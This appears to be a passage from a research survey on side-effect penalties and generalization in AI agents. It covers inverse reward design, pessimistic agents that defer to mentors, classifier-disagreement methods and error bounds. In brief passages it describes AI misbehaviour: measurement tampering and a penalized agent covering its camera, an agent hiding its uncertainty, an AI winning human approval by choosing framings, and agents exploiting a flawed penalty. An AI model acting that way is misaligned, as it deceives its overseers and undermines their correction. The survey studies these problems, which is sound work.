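Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the amount of training data depend on the distribution. The algorithm must still eventually stop with a good detector, but no one needs to know in advance when it will. Even under this definition, OOD detection is not always learnable when the in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It is learnable when a gap of at least $\tau$ separates the two, or when they don't overlap and either one has a sufficiently smooth density.

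Their basic procedure accepts an input as familiar only if no novel distribution consistent with the training data could have produced it. With a gap of $\tau$, it accepts inputs within $\tau$ of a training example. The detector never accepts a novel input, but it rejects familiar ones until the examples cover the familiar region. If the designer can bound the size of that region, the amount of data needed is also bounded.

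The limit can be very large. Five well-placed examples cover a line of length $10\tau$, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length needs billions. An agent using this detector during its warm-up would be safe but would reject nearly everything for a very long time.

These theorems also do not specify which inputs the detector should examine. If vases reappeared during training, a detector that examines states would find nothing new in the real room, and one that examines transitions would detect the difference only after the agent had broken a vase.

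### Treating the reward as evidence

An agent that recognizes a gap in its instructions still has to choose an action. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the agent treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the reward the designer intended. The written reward worked in the training environment, so it is informative about similar situations but provides little evidence about others.

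Their example is a robot that must reach a target, preferably over dirt and not grass. The designer never thought of lava, and the training map has none. In the formal version, a path $\xi$ has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of cells of each terrain it crosses, and its reward is a weighted sum $w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$. If $w^*$ are the intended weights, $\tilde w$ the written ones and $\tilde M$ the training environment, the agent assumes that

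$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\kappa\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

where $\pi$ describes how the robot would behave if it followed the written reward, and $\kappa$ expresses how competent the designer is. The designer is likely to write a reward that produces good behavior in training. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work back to the intended weights.

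Since no path in training crosses lava, every weight on lava explains the written reward equally well. Suppose the written reward gives each dirt cell a weight of −1 and each lava cell a weight of 0. The direct route crosses three dirt cells and two lava cells, while the detour crosses nine dirt cells. A robot that takes the written reward literally scores the direct route −3 and the detour −9, so it drives into the lava.

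Suppose the robot considers four equally likely weights for lava: +5, 0, −1 and −10. Their average is −1.5, which gives the direct route an expected reward of −6, so a robot that maximized expected reward would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case reward. The direct route is worth −23 if the weight is −10, so the robot takes the detour.

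In the tests, lava made up 5% of the map. The robot had no "lava" feature and received only 50 raw measurements for each cell, and the designer had fitted a reward to samples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided the lava. It did worse when a classifier first labeled every cell as one of the three known terrains, because the classifier could label lava as a target. The method also handled a case much like the blue and fragile objects, in which two sensors' readings always matched during training but conflicted on lava. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognized.

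Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, much as an impact penalty requires a baseline. Adding a constant to every feature doesn't affect the choices of an agent that maximizes expected reward, but it can change which option looks worst. If the reference point is the starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each path with the average features from training, which draws the robot towards situations like those it trained on. They expected the best reference point to vary between problems.

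The same caution makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that the robot could ask the designer about such cases. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the intended one. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of those values would probably not capture what the designer wanted. A learned penalty has a further problem because the method addresses uncertainty about rewards, not about what actions will do. A robot with the right reward could still break vases if it wrongly believed that broken vases reappear.

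### Pessimism about the world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, directed the agent's caution at its beliefs about the world. Their idealized agent assigns a probability to each of many world-models, which are complete accounts of how observations and rewards follow from actions. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, then picks the policy

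$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models it took and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true.

Suppose that after training in the sandbox, the agent assigns a probability of 0.90 to a model in which vases reappear everywhere, and 0.08 to a model in which they reappear only in the sandbox and breaking one elsewhere ends all reward. With $\beta = 0.85$, the agent considers only the optimistic model, so it rushes past the vase. With $\beta = 0.95$, it considers both models, so it walks past it.

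Cohen and Hutter turned this idea into a general guarantee. For any event $E$ that has not yet happened, and that the agent's models are rich enough to detect, there is a model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before $E$ cannot count against this model any more than against the truth. If $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true model $\mu$, and $c_E$ is the initial probability of the gloomy one divided by $w(\mu)$, then

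$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

The designer does not have to describe $E$ or know that it is harmful, which is close to what general impact penalties were meant to achieve. But if $w(\mu) = 0.1$ and $c_E = 0.01$, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999$. The theorem also assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, and computing the policy is intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

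Such an agent would be reluctant to try anything new, even something harmless, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can act in its place. The agent defers to the mentor when a plausible guess about the mentor's policy implies clearly more reward than the agent's own worst case, or when its worst case is zero reward whatever it does. They proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. Both results hold only in the limit, so they don't establish how long the agent needs supervision.

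### Asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) derives rates for an agent that can consult a mentor. At each step, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. Each action has some probability $\mu_t$ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only by asking.

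They assume *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ limits how quickly advice goes out of date as situations change. Plaut and colleagues proved that this assumption alone does not prevent catastrophe. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor never would.

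The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action. With 1,000 sections, $L = 1$ and an agent that can ask 100 questions in 100,000 steps, at least 900 sections stay unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess adds only 0.025 percentage points of risk on average, but about 45,000 wrong guesses reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to less than 1 in 50,000.

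The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. For some classes, the inputs must also be spread out. The agent learns to predict the mentor's actions and sometimes asks the mentor at random to check. It also asks before taking an action if the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. The agent makes few mistakes because it learns the mentor's policy, and those mistakes are small because it asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

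Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret then shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ over $T$ steps, and the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the input. A million steps would take about 100,000 questions with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. With ten dimensions, halving the regret would also require about two million times as many steps. The guarantee shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it is of little practical use for a robot with a camera, whose input has far more than ten dimensions.

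Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when it has only one attempt and its actions are irreversible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell later gave an algorithm for this setting that also relies on the mentor less over time. Liaw and Plaut (2026) replaced the mentor with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, and achieved the best possible performance in the limit under stronger assumptions.

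### Language-model agents that stop

Agents built from language models already act through email, files and other software. In 2025, Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues tested whether such agents would quit risky tasks. By default, the agents tended to go ahead even when there were signs of danger. When the prompt told them that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out negative consequences, safety ratings rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

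The agents therefore had some unused ability to recognize risk, and using it took little effort. But an improvement of 0.4 points leaves room for many failures, and a risk that the agent recognizes from its instructions differs from one that its training never covered.

Another 2025 study by Plaut, Khanh and Trinh examined the probabilities that language models assign to their answers on multiple-choice questions. Before the training that turns a model into a chat assistant, these probabilities match how often the answers are correct. Afterwards they don't, but correct answers still tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. A designer could therefore have the assistant ask for help when the probability of its answer falls below a threshold. The threshold would have to be set using test data, because answers assigned a probability of 90% might not be correct 90% of the time.

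### The costs of caution

A cautious agent may accomplish very little. Suppose one step in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel steps but also flags 5% of familiar ones. It raises about 51 alarms per 1,000 steps, and only about one is real. The person answering them may soon start approving everything. AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare novel steps are. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

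They reply that the agent can learn from a mentor which unprecedented actions are acceptable, and they prove that this caution need not limit its performance forever. This approach works best where novelty becomes rarer over time. In a world that keeps changing, the agent may never stop needing to ask the mentor questions.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as when it would make a driverless car crash. A safe fallback then has to be an action that suits the situation, such as slowing down and pulling over, and the agent needs to know that the action is still safe in unfamiliar conditions. Hard braking that is sensible on a dry road is risky on ice. When no option is clearly safe, Plaut would leave the decision to a supervisor, who may still choose to take the risk.

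The supervisor may not know what is safe in a new situation either. Plaut and colleagues think that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon the application if no such mentor is available. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognize a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have taken themselves. It is therefore safer for the agent to ask "what would you do?" than "may I do this?", although this limits the agent to what the mentor can do. Armstrong adds that people are sometimes uncertain about their own values in a new situation, and that asking them more questions will not resolve this uncertainty.

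An agent with bad goals might also hide its uncertainty. Plaut accepts this and presents asking for help as part of how designers should train an agent, not as a way to catch one already working against them.

A commenter told Armstrong that measures of uncertainty are great for suppressing many kinds of failure, but that anyone who expects them to catch every unknown danger will be disappointed. No one in this debate claims that they will catch every case. The objection is serious if a single missed case would be catastrophic, but for a cleaning robot, a detector that prevented half of the broken vases would be worth having.

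### Whether the warning comes in time

Detection helps only if it leaves time to respond. The car traveling at 15 meters per second on ice needs about 112 meters to stop. If it waits five seconds for a supervisor before braking, it needs a warning at least 187 meters from the wall. If it brakes before contacting the supervisor, 112 meters is enough. But a car that detects the ice only when it brakes at its usual distance of 20 meters will hit the wall, however accurate its detector is.

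Existing experiments test only part of this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered lava, so their measure captured caution before the harm, but the lava produced different sensor readings from every familiar terrain. A harder test would use a sandbox that looks like the deployment environment but where damage repairs itself. The detector's builders would not know which kinds of damage were temporary. Researchers would record how often the agent stopped or asked while it could still prevent permanent damage, and how much of its task it completed. Detection would come early enough if the agent avoided most of the permanent damage the first time it encountered each kind and still finished most of its work.

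## Extending the penalty's concepts to new situations

Stopping in front of a green wine glass keeps an agent from hitting it, but doesn't settle whether the agent's penalty for hitting blue, fragile things was about color or fragility. Armstrong wants agents to resolve more of these ambiguities themselves. *Concept extrapolation* is his term for extending a feature or concept from one world-model to another so that it keeps its purpose. When the concept is a goal, reward or penalty, he calls the process *value extrapolation*. For an impact penalty, this means extending the concept of "side effect" from the sandbox to the outside world as the designers would have wanted.

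Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, state this as a learning problem. The learner has labeled examples from a source distribution $p_S$, where the labels match a human concept $C$ perfectly, and unlabeled examples from a target distribution $p_T$. It has to produce a classifier $h$ that minimizes

$$\Pr_{x \sim p_T}\big[C(x) \neq h(x)\big]$$

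As with the blue and fragile objects, other concepts may match the source labels just as well.

### Syntactic and semantic penalties

Armstrong calls existing impact penalties "syntactic" because they measure distance from a baseline and ignore what objects like the sushi and the vase on the conveyor belts mean to people. He would prefer a "semantic" penalty that reflects which side effects people mind, and how much.

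The stepwise inaction baseline already handles both of these examples, so syntactic penalties cope with them better than the objection suggests. But that baseline fails in the case of the open front door, because it can't distinguish the effects a task is meant to achieve from those that are only a means to it. An agent can only make that distinction if it has information about what people want.

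The argument for syntactic penalties is that they work without information about human values. A penalty protects against a mistaken reward, but if designers learn both from the same people and data, both may be wrong in the same situations. Suppose the reward is dangerously wrong in 10% of new situations and the penalty fails in 10%. If the failures are independent, they occur together in 1% of situations, but if they have the same cause, they could occur together in 10%. AUP's results in SafeLife support this argument, since the agent protected green patterns without any information that they mattered.

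Armstrong accepts that an AI with fully correct values would easily handle the sushi and the vase. He thinks designers can make progress with much less, by giving the agent enough information about values to tell the two cases apart. The dispute therefore depends on whether an agent can reliably learn that limited information.

### Learning from what normally happens

In one research project Armstrong proposes, an agent learns to be conservative by observing worlds that are already going acceptably. Researchers would generate many scenes like those with the sushi and the vase and copy each one several times. Some copies would contain the AI agent, and others would contain simulated people or other artificial agents. Without interference from the AI, the people would eat their sushi, break few vases and generally have an acceptable time. The AI would then get a task, such as cleaning or moving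 objects. It would have to learn which side effects to avoid by observing how the features of these worlds vary together and change over time.

The plan keeps the problem small by programming the features in advance, so the agent doesn't have to discover the concept of a vase. Armstrong expected the first version to be far too conservative. For example, a surgical AI that tried to keep everything typical might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level. The next stage would reduce this conservatism while keeping most of the protection.

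A commenter asked how the approach would differ from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an agent infers a reward from behavior. The agent doesn't need to see anyone complete its task, because it can combine the inferred reward with a separate statement of the goal. The commenter had worked on one such method, which infers preferences implicit in the state of the world.

For example, suppose an agent finds an intact vase in a busy corridor and initially thinks there is a 0.5 probability that people care about it. The vase would have survived until now with probability 0.9 if they care and 0.2 if they don't, so finding it intact raises the probability that they care to $0.45/0.55 \approx 0.82$. Unlike Armstrong's project, which would need many comparable scenes, this inference needs only one, but it also needs a model of how people act and what their actions do. If broken vases reappear,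 as in the earlier sandbox, the vase is equally likely to be intact whether or not people care about it, so the probability stays at 0.5.

What normally happens is also an imperfect guide to what people want. If people often break vases, they may not mind, or they may be clumsy. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot learn both how rational an agent is and what it prefers without making normative assumptions. One such assumption is that the training worlds are going acceptably. It supplies some of the missing information about values, but the designer has to judge what is acceptable and choose the worlds accordingly.

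### Rewards that preserve background features

A reward learned in training does not depend on any feature that is always present there. In Armstrong's example, an AI learns to tell happy people from sad ones and ends up replacing people with humanoid robots. Everyone in the training data was human, so the learned reward does not penalize the replacement.

He suggested adding a preference for situations whose features resemble those in training. If $Q(e)$ is the probability of environment $e$ under the training model, then $R_M(e) = \log Q(e)$ is lower for less typical environments. He combined this with the training reward $R_\tau$ to give a *feature-preserving* reward,

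$$R_\tau^M = (\max R_\tau - R_\tau)\cdot R_M$$

where $\max R_\tau$ is the highest reward in the training environments. As an alternative, he offered $R_\tau + \alpha R_\tau^M$, with a positive constant $\alpha$.

Both formulas stop working when the agent does very well at its task. The table uses natural logarithms, a maximum training reward of 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$. Its last column adds $\alpha R_M$ directly to the training reward, which differs slightly from Armstrong's alternative.

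| Training reward $R_\tau$ | Probability $Q$ | $R_\tau^M$ | $R_\tau + 0.1R_\tau^M$ | $R_\tau + 0.1R_M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | −3.45 | 0.15 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.53 | 1.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 3.45 | 1.85 | 0.81 |

An unusual situation lowers the score at half the maximum reward, as intended, but has no effect at the maximum, where the factor $\max R_\tau - R_\tau$ is zero. An AI that earned the full reward by replacing people with happy robots would therefore not be penalized. If the agent earns more than anyone did in training, the factor becomes negative and strangeness raises the score. Adding $\alpha R_M$ directly avoids both problems, although the agent would still choose a situation with a probability of 0.001 over one with a probability of 0.5 if it gained more than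 about 0.62 in reward.

Armstrong presented his formula as one of many possible definitions and noted that it could obviously be improved. One improvement is to group similar environments. If a room has a million equally likely arrangements of furniture, each arrangement has a log probability of about −13.8, so even an ordinary room would count as very unusual. Another improvement is to limit how low $R_M$ can go, because the logarithm is infinitely negative for anything to which the model assigns zero probability.

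Even an improved version would probably be too restrictive. If time is one of the features, every moment after training is atypical. If everyone in the training data shares some trait, the agent is penalized when people without it are present. Armstrong suggested adding more labeled examples, including robots as well as people, so that the training reward reflects the difference. Designers could also let chosen features range beyond their training values, or let features that always occurred together vary separately, which he calls allowing features to *decorrelate*.

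Patients whose cancer treatment succeeded live longer, but they also complain about pain and pay more taxes. An AI that learned from their records could treat all of these as signs of success. A designer who let pain and taxes vary independently of survival would remove the AI's reason to preserve pain and taxes. Similarly, an automated taxi trained only on trips in which the car was yellow and the passengers survived has no reason to prefer survival to yellow paint. The designer could let speed and color vary but keep the absence of accidents fixed.

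Each permission also gives the agent new ways to go wrong, as Armstrong acknowledged. As with whitelisting, designers have to decide what is acceptable, and if they leave something out, the agent is usually too cautious. But they can exempt a feature from the penalty only if the model contains it.

### Training classifiers to disagree

An agent could also identify several possible meanings of its penalty and ask people which one they intended. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method of this kind, called DivDis, for image and text classifiers. In its running example, every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One rule could sort the photographs by animal and another by background. If the learner has found both rules, a single labeled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which is right.

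DivDis trains a neural network with several *heads*, separate output layers that share the rest of the network. If $f_i$ is the classifier formed by head $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is its prediction, training minimizes

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} D_{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big) + \lambda_2\sum_i D_{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The term $L(f_i)$ is the head's error on the labeled data. The middle term is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on unlabeled data from the new situation. It is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's. The last term keeps the shares of the labels a head predicts close to an expected distribution $p(y)$, so that the head can't give every new image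 the same label.

Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because two heads can disagree everywhere and still use the same feature. For example, one head could sort by background and the other could give the opposite answer on every new example. Once the heads differ, the program finds the new examples on which they disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the most accurate head.

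One test of DivDis used photographs in which every labeled waterbird was over water and every labeled landbird over land, while some unlabeled photographs broke the pattern. On the combination of bird and background where each method was least accurate, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy and an ordinary ensemble reached 34.8%. The ordinary ensemble fails here because each copy tends to learn the easiest feature. In this test, DivDis with four labels from the new data also beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

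Results were more mixed on other datasets. On images of tumors from an unfamiliar hospital, DivDis was 90.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method. On a set of celebrity photographs, when the researchers tuned both methods for worst-group accuracy, DivDis reached 55.0% on that measure and a method called JTT reached 81.1%. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 40.6%, while DivDis's stayed at 55.0%. DivDis therefore needed less information about the groups in advance, but it was not always the most accurate method when that information was available.

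### How often the candidate rules disagree

These methods depend heavily on the unlabeled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains models to disagree as much as possible on new data. DivDis worked best when the intended rule and the misleading one disagreed on half of the unlabeled examples, and D-BAT when they disagreed on all of them. Away from these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Choosing the second-best network architecture or pre-training method could also lower accuracy by 20 points.

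Benoit and colleagues also found no meaningful gain from training more than two hypotheses. This is discouraging for safety penalties because a real environment can have many features that varied together in training. The researchers also made the generous assumption that someone would always pick the best hypothesis. Asking people for more labels cannot help if none of the hypotheses is the intended rule.

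Daniels and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence with ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. ACE requires an estimate of the *mix rate*, the share of new examples on which the candidate concepts disagree, but the estimate only has to be a lower bound. For two classifiers $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the loss on unlabeled data, leaving out optional weights, is

$$\frac{1}{k_{01}}\sum_{i\in T_{01}}\big[\ell(0\mid x_i,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x_i,\theta_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k_{10}}\sum_{i\in T_{10}}\big[\ell(1\mid x_i,\theta_1)+\ell(0\mid x_i,\theta_2)\big]$$

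where $\ell(y \mid x,\theta)$ is the loss for classifier $\theta$ if the label of $x$ were $y$. $T_{01}$ contains the $k_{01}$ examples most likely to get a 0 from $\theta_1$ and a 1 from $\theta_2$, and $T_{10}$ contains the $k_{10}$ most likely to get the reverse. The classifiers learn to disagree more confidently on these examples, and this part of the loss puts no pressure on the rest.

In the earlier room with 100 objects, the color rule and the fragility rule disagree on 40 objects, 10 that are blue and sturdy and 30 that are fragile but not blue. The mutual information between the two rules is about 0.02 nats, compared with about 0.69 for two copies of the color rule. DivDis pushes mutual information toward zero, so it should come close to finding the right pair. D-BAT would push the two rules to disagree on all 100 objects, although the right pair agrees on 60.

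With a lower bound of 10%, split evenly between the two kinds of object, ACE looks for 5 of each, and the room has enough of both. With a lower bound of 50%, it looks for 25 of each, but only 10 objects are blue and sturdy, so ACE would train on at least 15 mistaken labels. One variant drops the even split and could handle unequal groups, but a bound of 50% would still be too high because the room has only 40 disagreements.

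Tests on six image and text datasets showed the same pattern. With a lower bound of 0.1, ACE beat the other methods when the true mix rate was 0.1, but it got worse as the rate increased. With a lower bound of 0.5, it beat them at mix rates of 0.5 and above and did poorly below that. Daniels and colleagues also report competitive results at detecting *measurement tampering*, where a system makes its sensors show a good outcome that has not occurred. This task is more similar than bird classification to the problem of a penalized agent covering its camera.

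These versions of all three methods need unlabeled examples of the new situation. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to avoid needing a separate set of such examples. For an impact penalty, designers could sometimes collect images from the deployment site before the agent acts there. This would work for a green wine glass on a table, but not for effects that nobody has seen because only the agent can cause them.

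### The CoinRun claim

Aligned AI, a company co-founded by Armstrong and Gorman, applied ACE to an agent in the game CoinRun. Agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand wall had learned to run to the wall. The trained agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and without any reward (Armstrong, Maranhão et al., 2023, *CoinRun*). ACE compared images from these levels with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the wall and one for getting the coin.

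A person could then look at one image for each candidate and choose the right candidate. After that, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version had no human help and maximized the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
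| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The ACE agent is impressive because it needed little human feedback and because it went back after running past the coin, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. But the ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and it had extra practice in the new levels that the standard agent lacked. That practice was only 0.05% as long as the original training, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the agents. Giving the standard agent the same practice, with the wall as its reward, would have shown whether it does.

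The paper's title claims that goal misgeneralization has been solved, but Armstrong and colleagues tested the algorithm on one game and described it as proprietary. Kahn (2023) reported the result in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* with the condition "if it holds up in real-world testing". No independent replication appears to have been published. The loss function that Daniels and colleagues published in 2025 makes independent tests easier, but their paper concentrates on classifiers, not agents.

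A safety penalty would have to work sooner than ACE did in CoinRun, because an agent that had to explore 50 rooms before it learned to apply its penalty correctly could break many vases. Armstrong told Kahn that he saw good progress with about 25 examples, and that the company was aiming for an agent that finds the right objective the first time it encounters unfamiliar data.

### Choosing between candidate penalties

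Until someone chooses between the candidates, an agent can try to satisfy all of them, but maximizing their average is not always prudent. Armstrong described an AI trained on videos of happy people, whose goal could be to make people happy or to make videos of happy people. Suppose one plan scores 0.01 for happy people and 1 for videos, while another scores 0.5 for both. The first has the higher average, 0.505 against 0.5. Armstrong suggested maximizing the sum of the logarithms instead. The first plan then scores −4.6 and the second −1.4, so the AI would choose the second, which makes people happy as well as making videos.

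People can choose between candidate extensions of a concept only if they understand them. A commenter on Armstrong's work was fairly optimistic about detecting when an advanced AI's concepts that agreed in training diverge in a new situation, but didn't know what the AI should do next. An image classifier can show a person two pictures, but an advanced AI's concepts might be too complicated to display. The AI could use its own intelligence to work out how to ask people what they mean, but only if it wanted to learn the answer, so the procedure would no longer protect against an AI with the wrong motives.

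Another commenter argued that agents capable of dangerous scientific work would solve the problem unaided. Such an agent would notice that "get the coin" and "reach the wall" fit all its evidence equally well, and would run an experiment or ask someone. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to notice the ambiguity, but it doesn't establish that they will want to consult people about which goal the designers meant. They would have to consult people because, in levels that give no reward, no experiment on the coin or the wall can show which goal was meant.

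### When people have no settled preference

A penalty's designers sometimes don't know how it should apply. Armstrong imagines an AI that runs a company and has to increase its share price. The AI develops semi-sentient teddy bears, made partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. The government bans further production and the company closes. The shareholders now own the only such bears, which bring them status and are excellent companions.

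Someone could try to compare the value of the bears with the lost share price, but it is harder to decide whether making the bears was acceptable. Armstrong felt he needed to think more and know more, for instance about whether the bears can suffer. He distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are not yet determined. If a preference is not yet determined, people's answers may depend on which comparison comes to mind first, such as pets, servants or medical research.

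Side effects can raise the same difficulty. In Armstrong's example, even a harmless company might hire someone who then spends their salary on making the bears. An advanced AI that foresaw this would have to decide whether to hire someone else at a higher cost. If people have no preferences on the question yet, a semantic penalty can't use them to settle it.

Armstrong thinks an AI should learn how people extend their values to new situations, since people usually do this without disaster. They may disagree about the bears, but they rarely conclude that a company should hack the stock ticker. He also suggested giving an AI broad rules, such as avoiding slavery, that become stricter as the world grows less like the training environment. In very unfamiliar situations, the AI would have to satisfy nearly every natural reading of each rule. He doesn't expect designers to settle every case in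 advance. If workers remove most of the odd objects before they reach a sorting robot, the robot only needs a way to handle the few that get through.

Learning from people is riskier when the AI can influence them. If their judgment depends on the first comparison they hear, an AI that describes the bears as pets may get a different answer from one that describes them as servants. An AI could then get approval by choosing the comparison, without lying or breaking a rule.

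A syntactic penalty has an advantage in such cases because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. If making the bears greatly changed how well the AI could achieve its auxiliary goals, AUP would discourage the plan whether or not people had formed an opinion of it. But AUP would also discourage an equally large change that everyone wanted, and it wouldn't penalize making the bears if doing so didn't affect the AI's ability to achieve those goals.

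## Whether low error in training limits harm after deployment

People who expect a learned penalty to keep working after deployment and people who doubt it agree that the penalty will contain some errors. They disagree about whether a small average error in the sandbox keeps harm small after deployment. Several theorems address this question, but their conclusions differ because they rest on different measures of error and different assumptions about what changes at deployment.

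### The basic bound

Call a state together with an action a *situation*. Let $p(x)$ be the correct penalty in situation $x$ and $\hat p(x)$ the learned one. Let $\mu_T(x)$ be the share of training spent in $x$, and $\mu_\pi(x)$ the share of its time that an agent with policy $\pi$ spends there. The penalty's expected error under the agent's own behavior then satisfies

$$\sum_x \mu_\pi(x)\,|\hat p(x)-p(x)| \;=\; \sum_x \frac{\mu_\pi(x)}{\mu_T(x)}\,\mu_T(x)\,|\hat p(x)-p(x)| \;\le\; C\sum_x \mu_T(x)\,|\hat p(x)-p(x)|$$

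where $C$ is the largest value of $\mu_\pi(x)/\mu_T(x)$. The last sum is the average error in training, so the error in use is at most $C$ times the error in training.

Suppose one situation makes up 0.0001 of training and the penalty there is wrong by 1, while the penalty is exact everywhere else. The average training error is 0.0001. An agent that spends half its time in that situation after deployment has an expected error of 0.5. The ratio $C$ is 5,000, so the bound is 5,000 times 0.0001, or 0.5, which equals the expected error. If the situation never came up in training, $C$ is infinite and the training error sets no limit on the error after deployment.

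Researchers call $C$ a *concentrability coefficient*. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a version for a reward function that a program learns from the total reward of each episode. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the predicted total for any policy is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $n$ the number of training episodes and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct. To guarantee the same accuracy, an agent with $C = 5{,}000$ needs 5,000 times as much training data as one that behaves exactly as in training.

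The result is encouraging in that $C$ compares single steps rather than whole episodes. Suppose the training policy made 20 left-or-right choices by flipping a coin, and no choice affected the next. An agent that always goes left chooses left at each step twice as often as the training policy did, so $C$ is 2. But it produces the sequence of 20 lefts about a million times as often, so a bound that compared whole sequences would be useless.

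However, designers who learn a penalty once and then leave it unchanged do not know which policy the agent will adopt, so training must cover every policy it might adopt. If training divides its time equally among $N$ situations, $C$ can never exceed $N$, whatever the agent does. For a world with six states and four actions, that limit is 24. SafeLife has billions of states, so the limit is far too large to help.

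Pessimistic learners, which assume the worst where data are scarce, need less coverage. According to *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), they can compete with an optimal policy if the data cover what that policy visits. Without this coverage, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than the policy that collected the data, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Designers can only estimate the coefficient that measures coverage because, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it depends on an optimal policy that nobody knows yet.

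The bound also requires the correct penalty to be the same in training and deployment. AUP's penalty of 0.18 was correct in the sandbox with reappearing vases, but the correct penalty in the real room was 1.8. Designers who tested the agent in the sandbox would have measured an error of zero, but the bound would not have applied to the room, even if the agent had visited every situation equally often in both places.

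### Shift that the agent causes

An agent that maximizes reward may seek out a situation where the ratio is 5,000, rather than encounter it by chance. Lindner and colleagues note that designers find the task fairly easy to specify, while the part of the reward that covers the surroundings has to allow for everything else that can happen. Errors are therefore more likely in this second part, which the penalty is supposed to supply.

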